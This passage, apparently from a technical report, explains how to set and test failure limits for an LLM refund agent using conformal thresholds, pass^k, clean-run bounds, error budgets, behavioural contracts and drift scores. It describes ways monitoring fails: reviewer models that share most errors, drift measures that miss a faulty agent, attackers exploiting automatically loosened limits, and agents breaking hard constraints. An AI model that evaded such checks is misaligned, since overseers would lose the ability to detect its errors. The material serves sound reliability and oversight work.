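*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to models that translate ordinary questions into database queries. Four specialised models each wrote 50 queries per question. Software grouped the queries that returned the same result and used the share in the largest group as the score. In each of 200 random splits, half of the 508 questions were used to set the threshold and the other half to test it.

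With a target error rate of 10%, the systems answered 74% to 92% of the questions and declined the rest. They gave wrong answers to 9.4% to 10.1% of all questions, close to the target.

Those results used strict grading, in which a query had to return the same result as the reference query on dozens of versions of the database. Researchers usually test on one version, where a wrong query can return the right result by chance. Systems that Liu and colleagues calibrated this way also appeared to meet the target, but their risk was 13% to 20% under strict grading. For two of the models, database experts judged the answers and estimated the risk at 17.2% and 20.0%. The experts also rejected 15% to 18% of the answers that passed strict grading.

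The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the grades. If the shop graded a refund as correct whenever the customer didn't complain again, it would grade nearly every undeserved refund as correct.

### How thresholds fail

A threshold can fail when the inputs change. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, such as from trivia questions to questions typed into a search engine. The systems missed a 10% error target in 14 of 16 transfers, and adjusting the threshold as errors came to light did not reduce the number of misses. A monitor given the right answer to every case, including declined ones, never missed the target. These transfers were hard, with the models wrong on at least 40% of the new data, but a new product line or model version could also invalidate the shop's threshold.

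The shop would learn about errors mostly from escalated complaints, because an employee examines those but not the refunds that the agent pays on its own. The shop should therefore also send a random sample of these refunds to an employee, and recalibrate when the results change.

A confidence threshold low enough to accept a useful number of right answers also accepts confident errors. In Sánchez's test with irrelevant documents, six models gave confidence ratings of at least 80% for 72% of their wrong answers, or about half under a provisional regrading. If such errors also appear among the graded cases, conformal risk control declines more often. Liu and colleagues found that a score based on a single database could meet a 5% error ceiling only by declining every question. With a score based on many databases, three of the four models could answer 56% to 63% of questions under the same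 ceiling.

Employees also need time to review the cases that the agent declines. If it declines 24% of 50,000 complaints a month, they must review about 12,000, or 400 a day. At five minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of work a month, enough for six full-time employees. If they can handle only 350 a day, the backlog grows by 50 a day and reaches 1,500 after a month. Employees who hurry to catch up will miss more errors. Reviewing the complaints with the highest expected loss (q × E) first reduces the harm. So does holding overdue refunds, because paying them automatically would include the doubtful ones that the agent had declined to decide.

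A good average can also hide poor results in a subgroup. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in every answer. It correctly answered every question that needed two linked lookups, but only two-thirds of those that needed five. If the shop's error rate is 1% on 95% of complaints and 21% on the other 5%, perhaps those in a mixture of languages, the average is still 2%.

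*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by controlling the risk within each group, which requires enough graded cases from each one. For a 2% target, the formula requires at least 49 cases per group, even if none is wrong. The shop would have to grade about 980 random complaints to find 49 from a group that makes up 5% of them.

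### What caution costs

Developers sometimes complain that cautious thresholds make a system useless. In Kotte's tests, for example, simple thresholds achieved low error rates only by declining 85% to 87% of cases. A customer with a valid claim may also give up while waiting for a review.

But an agent that can't decline is hard to use in a larger system. Afoud and Wu observe that other software then receives "either a plausible answer or nothing" and can't tell whether the answer is sound. If the agent declines to handle a refund request, the request appears in a queue where somebody can deal with it, while a wrong refund may go unnoticed and be repeated. The rule's cost for an error should include the time before someone notices it.

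How cautious to be depends on the costs. For the 99 complaints above, with a perfect reviewer at $4 per case, the totals are:

| Threshold | Reviews | Wrong decisions | Total if an error costs $200 | Total if an error costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 0 | 14 | $2,800 | $140 |
| 0.6 | 13 | 7 | $1,452 | $122 |
| 0.7 | 24 | 4 | $896 | $136 |
| 0.8 | 35 | 2 | $540 | $160 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 0 | $204 | $204 |
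| Review everything | 99 | 0 | $396 | $396 |

When an error costs $200, the most cautious threshold is the best choice, even though the agent declines more than half of the complaints. It still costs about half as much as reviewing every complaint. When an error costs $10, that threshold costs more than acting on every complaint.

Song suggests tracking how often an agent abstains unnecessarily. If employees approve nearly everything the agent escalates, the shop can consider a lower threshold. The shop should be slower to trust the zero errors in the row for 0.9, because 48 decisions without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. The shop would need about 150 graded decisions in that range without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%.

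## Setting and testing the failure rate the system may have

The agent uses a threshold on each decision to determine when to hand a complaint over, but the shop's owner can't tell from the threshold how many wrong refunds to expect in a month, or whether that number is acceptable. The owner needs a limit on the failure rate of the whole system, including the model, the checks, the gate and the employees, and enough test runs to show that the system meets it.

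### Who sets the limit

Whoever is accountable for the harm should set the limit, because it depends on how much harm the shop can bear. Suppose the owner will accept losing $10,000 a month to wrong refunds. At an average of $40 each, that is 250 refunds, or 0.5% of 50,000 complaints. An engineer can estimate how many more reviews and delays a lower limit would cause, but has no special knowledge of what the shop can afford to lose. In Song's method, the business owner approves the intended behaviour, while an engineering lead helps to write the evidence requirements and maintains the tests.

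Official documents also set no maximum failure rate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Organisations that follow it decide for themselves how much risk they will tolerate and measure their systems against that. Song notes that the framework names four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) without prescribing an engineering process. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many of those used in hiring or credit scoring but probably not a shop's refund agent. High-risk systems need an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout their lives. Their instructions must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it, but the article sets no minimum. These requirements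 were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases to December 2027.

### Success on every run

A system with a high average success rate can still be unlikely to succeed on every one of several runs. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds on all of k independent runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. If every run succeeds with probability p, then pass^k is p^k. When p is 95%, pass^8 is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, so it rises with k while pass^k falls.

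To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and averages this ratio over the tasks:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the ratio is the share of those choices that contain only successes. If a task succeeds in nine runs out of ten, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and nine of them leave out the failure. The estimate of pass^8 is therefore 9/45, or 20%. Raising the observed success rate of 0.9 to the eighth power gives 43%, but that method overestimates pass^k on average. An estimate from one task is very rough, so only the average over many tasks is worth reporting.

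Two agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k. An agent that is right 95% of the time on every kind of complaint has a pass^8 of 66%. An agent that always gets the same 95% of complaints right and the other 5% wrong has a pass^8 of 95%. The second agent is much easier to manage, because the shop can find the complaints it gets wrong and send them to an employee.

Real agents are somewhere in between. In τ-bench, an agent handles returns, exchanges and cancellations for customers simulated by a second language model, and software compares the final database with the only correct outcome. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on one try and about 25% on all eight tries. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%. Yao and colleagues point out that a run can pass this test even if the agent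 broke the rules by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it. Abichandani and colleagues observe that pass^k also doesn't measure how far a failed run got, because it records only success or failure.

Current models are much better, but the gap has not closed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, which differ in names, clause order or pictures. The strictest score requires a model to answer correctly in all 16 runs of a family, four for each variant.

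| Model | One run | Four runs of one question | All 16 runs of a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single run but averaged only 86% on whole families. Repeating one question lowered their scores by at most about two points, while requiring correct answers to all four variants in a family lowered them much more. When a leading model failed in a family, it usually failed on just one variant. A shop that repeatedly tests only one wording of each complaint would therefore miss many failures that other wordings cause.

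These percentages don't apply to refunds. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. The models also worked without tools. A single person answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time.

### How many clean runs a limit needs

Suppose the shop runs its agent on n test complaints and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were q, the probability of such a clean result would be (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has at least a 5% chance of producing it is

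q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shop can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below this value. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the same formula to decide how many times to run a model on an exam question before concluding that a candidate cannot pass by copying the model's answer. If the model fails all five of five runs, its chance of passing could still be as high as 45%.

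| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Wrong decisions in 50,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13,000 |
| 29 | 10% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 250 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

To support the owner's limit of 0.5%, the shop therefore needs about 600 runs with no failures. A single failure raises the number needed, for example from about 300 to about 470 for a limit of 1%. If engineers repair the fault, they are then testing a different system, so the count starts again.

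No number of clean runs can show that the risk is zero. An agent that fails once in 1,000 complaints has a 74% chance of getting through 300 without a failure, and would still make about 50 wrong decisions a month. The calculation assumes that the test complaints are independent and come from the same mix as the real ones. Running the kettle complaint 300 times shows only how the agent handles that complaint. If the check that grades the runs catches only half of the wrong decisions, 300 apparently clean runs support a limit of about 2%.

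Testing alone can't show that a system meets a very strict limit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule above, showing this from test flights would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years. Limits that strict have to be enforced in code, like the block on refunds above the price paid.

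Teams often watch results as they arrive and stop when the numbers look good. This invalidates the 95% figure, because it gives a bad system many chances to pass by luck. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a test that allows early stopping. To show a success rate above 80%, for example, a team can start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.125 after each success and halve it after each failure. If the true success rate is 80%, the score stays level on average (0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1), and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The team can accept the system as soon as the score reaches 20. This takes at least 26 successes, compared with 14 in a test whose length is fixed beforehand.

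### Targets for each kind of case

Song sets targets for each scenario, a kind of situation such as a complaint that contains personal data. Each case is run 3 to 5 times. For rules about safety and about when to abstain, every case must pass every run. For rules about quality, at least 95% of cases must pass every run.

Even meeting the 100% target for release does not guarantee that the rule will hold. Suppose a safety rule has 20 test cases and the agent passes each one five times. If all 100 runs were independent, they would support a failure rate below 3%. But repeated runs of the same case tend to agree. If they always agreed, the test would amount to 20 runs and support only a rate below 14%. Song concedes that the 95% threshold gives only a rough indication when there are few cases but calls the safety threshold "absolute". An absolute threshold is reasonable for blocking a release,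 since one observed breach is enough to show a problem, but observing no breach is much weaker evidence that the rule will hold.

Separate targets prevent a better average from hiding a worse safety rule. Song illustrates this with invented figures for an agent that approves product reviews. An engineer edits the prompt so that the agent sends fewer harmless reviews to a person:

| Test cases | Passed before | Passed after |
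|---|---|---|
| 120 ordinary reviews | 114 | 119 |
| 40 with an unclear or outdated policy | 38 | 38 |
| 20 that the agent should settle itself | 10 | 17 |
| 20 that contain personal data | 20 | 17 |
| All 200 | 182 (91%) | 191 (95.5%) |

The total improves although the agent now publishes three reviews containing personal data. (The paper gives the new total as 93.5%, which doesn't match its own rows.) Under Song's rule, the three breaches block the release. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for the same reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have a good average.

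Small differences between versions may also be due to chance, so Song runs both versions on the same cases and counts the cases that only one version passes. If the new version fixes eight cases and breaks two, McNemar's test gives (|8 − 2| − 1)² / (8 + 2) = 2.5. The result must exceed 3.84 to count as significant at the 5% level, so these ten cases don't establish an improvement.

### Error budgets

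Engineers who run large websites turn a tolerance into an error budget, the number of failures a service may have in a given period. They can release changes until the budget is used up, and then they stop and work on reliability. The shop's budget would be 250 wrong refunds a month. If a new prompt caused 40 a day, the budget would last just over six days.

The shop doesn't see every wrong refund, however, so it must estimate the number from a sample. If employees re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and find eight mistakes, the best estimate is 400 a month, but anything from about 170 to 790 would fit the sample. The shop couldn't be sure that it had exceeded its budget. It would need a larger sample, or a rule for acting on uncertain evidence, such as halting releases whenever the best estimate is over the budget.

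Song also sets a budget for unnecessary abstentions, so that an agent can't meet its safety targets by escalating everything. The budget for prohibited actions is zero.

### Contracts that allow recovery

Some failures matter only if the agent doesn't correct them. Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts distinguish hard constraints, which the agent may never break, from soft ones, which it may break briefly. C_hard(t) and C_soft(t) are the shares of each kind that hold at step t. An agent satisfies a contract at level (p, δ, k) if, in sessions that begin under the required conditions,

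P(C_hard(t) = 1 at every step t) ≥ p

P(whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, it is back to at least 1 − δ by step t + k) ≥ p

Here p is the required probability, δ the tolerated shortfall and k the recovery window in steps. This k is unrelated to the number of runs in pass^k. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes 1 − δ as a level of confidence, which differs from the definition that Bhardwaj and colleagues restate.

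The shop might have four soft constraints on a conversation: a polite tone, a short answer, no repeated questions and a clear next step. With δ = 0.25, the agent may break one of them at a time. If it breaks two at once, k = 2 gives it two more steps to recover. With p = 0.95, at least 95% of conversations must stay within these limits, and at least 95% must break no hard constraint. A constraint should be soft only if the shop can still correct the mistake when the agent breaks it, so the ban on disclosing another customer's address has to be a hard constraint.

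Agents don't always obey constraints labeled hard. In the original study of 1,980 sessions with seven models, compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88% to 100%. Bhardwaj and colleagues separate enforcing a contract from measuring how often an agent satisfies it.

### Combining components

Engineers often estimate the reliability of a chain by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts, as the original contracts framework did. If one agent decides on the refund, another writes the reply and each is right 95% of the time, the product is about 90%. Multiplying assumes that the failures are independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove what happens when two components tend to fail together. If h₁ and h₂ are 1 when a component succeeds and 0 when it fails, then

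P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + Cov(h₁, h₂)

P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + Cov(h₁, h₂)

The covariance is positive when the components tend to fail on the same tasks. In a chain where both must succeed, the true reliability is then higher than the product of their success rates, so multiplying gives a cautious estimate. If one component backs up or reviews the other, both fail together more often than the product of their failure rates suggests, and a shop that relies on that product will trust its reviewer too much.

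One study measured how often two agents fail on the same task, using 18,000 handoffs between them and ordinary code to score the results. When both agents used the same small model, each failed on nearly 40% of tasks. Both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. In 90% of the tasks on which either agent failed, both did. Part of this could come from the first agent passing bad work to the second. But when two copies of the model worked without seeing each other's output, both still failed on about 83% of the tasks on which either did.

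Switching one agent in the handoff to a different model lowered the overlap from 90% to between 74% and 79%. Whether the new model came from the same company or another one made no consistent difference. The replacements also differed in ability, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better or worse one.

Suppose the shop has a second copy of its model review every decision, and each copy is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 125 complaints a month. If their errors overlapped by 80%, both would be wrong on about 2,200. The measured overlaps come from models that failed far more often, so the shop would have to measure the overlap for its own model.

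A lower bound on the reliability of a chain doesn't need any assumption about dependence. If m steps succeed with probabilities p₁ to p_m, the chance that all of them succeed is at least

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_m − (m − 1)

For four steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the assumption-free bound gives 96%, almost the same as multiplying the success rates. For four steps at 75%, it gives zero, while multiplying gives 32%. The bound is therefore useful only when the components are reliable.

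Bhardwaj and colleagues measure how often pairs and triples of components succeed together, then compute the lowest overall success rate consistent with those measurements and their sampling error. On 717 tasks with four agents, all four succeeded 53.3% of the time. The guaranteed minimum was 24.6% using pairs alone and 41.2% using both pairs and triples. They also show why it is risky to rely on a standard statistical model of the dependence between components. In simulations where that model was slightly wrong, its lower bound, which should hold 95% of the time, held in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data brought the bound closer to a wrong estimate.

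The shop can avoid most of this by testing the whole process from complaint to reply and counting the failures. The more elaborate methods are for systems whose parts nobody has run together. Either way, the result holds only for the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of components in the test.

### Retesting and drift

A model upgrade therefore invalidates the earlier result, even if the new model is better on average. Rabanser and colleagues reported in February 2026 that large gains in ability across 15 models released over two years had brought only small gains in reliability. On Humanity's First Exam, however, the share of families that Claude Fable answered perfectly rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. An upgrade can therefore bring a large improvement, but the shop still has to find out whether it does so for refunds.

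Song treats a change of model, prompt, tool or policy as a new release that needs its own tests. For each change, the developers run 5% to 15% of the test cases, always including those for every safety scenario and every fault they have fixed. Before release, they run the full set, including some cases they keep hidden from whoever writes the prompts. Once somebody inspects a hidden case to find a fault, it joins the ordinary tests and a new hidden case replaces it.

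Providers can also change a model without notice, so the shop should repeat its tests on a schedule. A weekly set of 300 runs has a 99.8% chance of showing at least one failure if the failure rate has risen to 2%, but only a 78% chance if it has risen to 0.5%.

Between tests, software can compare the agent's recent actions with a baseline. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

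D = Σ P_i × ln(P_i / Q_i)

P_i is the recent share of action i and Q_i is its share in the baseline. Suppose the agent used to refund 60% of complaints, refuse 25% and escalate 15%, and now refunds 75%, refuses 15% and escalates 10%. D is then about 0.05. It would be zero if the shares had not changed. The shop would compare D with its values in an ordinary week. Bhardwaj's contracts use a drift score that, by default, weights broken constraints at 60% and a related measure of how much the actions have changed at 40%.

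A drift measure cannot show whether the agent is faulty or the cases it handles have changed. A bad batch of kettles, for example, would lead to more refunds, all of them deserved. The measure can also miss a fault, because the agent could start refunding the wrong customers while the overall shares stayed the same. Drift is a reason to examine a sample of decisions, which shows whether the failure rate has changed. Bensalem and colleagues list two related unsolved problems: how a contract should degrade as conditions drift, and how to calculate reliable bounds from production records, which are rarely independent.

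### Loosening the limits

Researchers disagree about whether software may relax its own limits. Marín and Chaudhary argue that it may only tighten them or stop the agent. If the software loosened its limits after a quiet period, an attacker could behave well until then and attack afterward. Marín and Chaudhary haven't tested their system experimentally. RATION, the system that tracks running totals of an agent's actions, relaxes its limits by raising its warning thresholds after each intervention.

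If limits can only tighten, the effects of false alarms can add up. If each one cut the shop's $3,000 daily refund cap by 10%, twenty would leave it at about $365, and most customers with valid claims would have to wait, so somebody must be able to raise the cap again. The attack that Marín and Chaudhary describe depends on the software loosening limits automatically. The shop can therefore let the software tighten limits at once but require a person to look at fresh test results before loosening them. RATION's approach is safer for warnings than for firm limits.

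Song applies a similar rule to software that automatically improves an agent, for example by rewriting its prompt. The software may propose any change to the agent but may never change the acceptance criteria.
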